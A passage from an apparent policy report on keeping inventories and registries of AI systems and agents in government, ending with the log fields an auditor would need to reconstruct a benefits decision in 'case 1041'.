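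The exclusion is understandable, since few agencies could negotiate special terms for every office program, but it is broad. The same word-processor feature might correct one caseworker's spelling and summarise a claimant's medical evidence for another. The summary can affect a decision, but in the 2025 federal inventory this use would have appeared only in the separate file for common products.

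The benefits agency could therefore list AI by what staff use it for, with an entry for any feature whose output goes into a claim file or affects the order in which caseworkers take up claims. Caseworkers would have to report some of these uses themselves, because a network scan could show that the word processor contacted an AI service but not whether anyone relied on the summary.

For software outside these exclusions, the 2024 guidance required agencies to make contractors notify them and get their acceptance before adding new AI features to a product under contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Guidance to Advance Federal AI Acquisition*. Agencies could then have updated the registry before the feature was in use. The White House replaced the guidance in April 2025.

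The agency's direct supplier may not know about every change either. It might buy a language model from a developer, run it on a cloud company's computers and hire another firm to connect it to the agency's records. GSA's June revision tries to address this by passing duties down the supply chain. Holland & Knight (2026) describes separate terms for model developers, system operators, integrators and service providers, with the main contractor responsible for including the right terms in each subcontract. This makes one company answerable for collecting the information, though it can still report only what its suppliers disclose.

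### Listing AI agents

AI agents are harder to list because staff can create many of them quickly and give them different powers. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) interviewed people who work with agents in companies. Nearly all of them thought an inventory had to come first, showing which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. The paper also describes a concern that staff were creating thousands of agents without clear accountability. The interviews are evidence of what practitioners want from an inventory, but they don't show whether having one makes anybody more accountable.

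*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five agent registry designs, several of which mainly help software find an agent and learn what it can do. In Google's A2A system, for instance, an agent's owner publishes a file describing the agent on their own website. The owner can presumably edit that file at any time, so an auditor would need dated copies. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a managed directory for a single organisation, is closer to a model inventory.

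*AgentHub* (2025) proposes borrowing safeguards from the registries that programmers use to share code. Publishers would sign their entries, a public log would record changes, and each entry would list the other agents and services the agent depends on. Publishers could also mark an agent as outdated or revoke it. The list of dependencies would be especially useful to the benefits agency, which could search for every agent that relied on a faulty payroll service.

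An agent's powers can change while it is working. Since October 2026, developers using OpenAI's service for building agents have been able to replace the tools available in an existing session and let an agent schedule its own follow-up tasks. A registry entry that was correct when the agent started could be wrong an hour later. The registry can list the tools an agent is allowed to have, but the log must record which ones it had when it took each action.

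The log should also record whether a person or a model approved each action, because OpenAI and Anthropic now let a model approve or deny some of an agent's requests.

Laws may not cover many AI agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's planned database will record each system and its provider but won't link the system's later actions to that entry. It estimates that most agents probably fall outside Annex III and therefore the main duty to register. US bank supervisors have also excluded agentic AI from their model risk guidance.

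*Law at the Speed of AI* discusses Werbach's proposal for a tiered agent registration system modelled on company law. Registration would record an agent's function, the organisation responsible for it, the data it may use and its degree of autonomy. In return, the organisation would receive legal protections, an incentive that voluntary registers lack. But if the protections were too generous, they could reduce the consequences that make registration worthwhile for everyone else.

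### Reconstructing case 1041

An up-to-date registry may not help a claimant who challenges an old decision, because the auditor needs to know what the system was like when the decision was made. In case 1041, a caseworker took nine seconds to accept a recommendation to investigate. An auditor could reconstruct that decision only if the agency had saved six fields.

| Field | Entry for case 1041 | What the auditor can do with it |
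|---|---|---|
| Case number and times | 1041; recommendation shown at 09:14:02 and decision made at 09:14:11 on 10 March 2026 | Find the claim, and see how long the decision took |
| System hash | The hash for version 3.2, covering its weights, code and settings | Find the exact system that scored the claim |
| Input | A saved copy of the data the tool received | Detect errors in the data, even if staff later corrected the claim file |
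| Output | Score of 0.71; "Investigate" | See what the caseworker saw, and check it by rerunning the tool |
| Decision and decision-maker | Investigate; caseworker 17 | Establish whether it was an override, and whom to question |
| Reason | None required | See what the agency asked the caseworker to explain |

The hash is useful only if the agency also keeps the files it identifies. For a tool that includes a rented language model, the agency would have to save the model's summary as part of the classifier's input. It would also have to record the provider, host and snapshot in the second field. The auditor could then rerun the classifier after the provider retired the language model, but could not test why the summary left something out.

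The auditor can use the hash to look up the owner, risk tier and test results in the model inventory, so the six fields leave them out. This works only if the inventory keeps its old entries and gives them lasting identifiers. Many entries in the US federal inventory lack such identifiers. The agency must also prevent staff from changing a log row without leaving a trace, and keep each row for as long as the claimant can challenge the decision.

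Saving the input for every claim creates another large store of sensitive personal data that somebody could steal or misuse. The agency could reduce that risk by encrypting the copies and letting staff open them only for an appeal or an audit. If it saved only a hash of each input, an auditor could check whether a surviving copy was genuine but could not recover lost or overwritten data.

With the full set, an ombudsman could rerun version 3.2 on the claimant's original data and check whether it still recommended an investigation. If the inventory had no record of testing that version for errors by age group, the ombudsman could ask the Director of Claims Integrity why the agency had released it.
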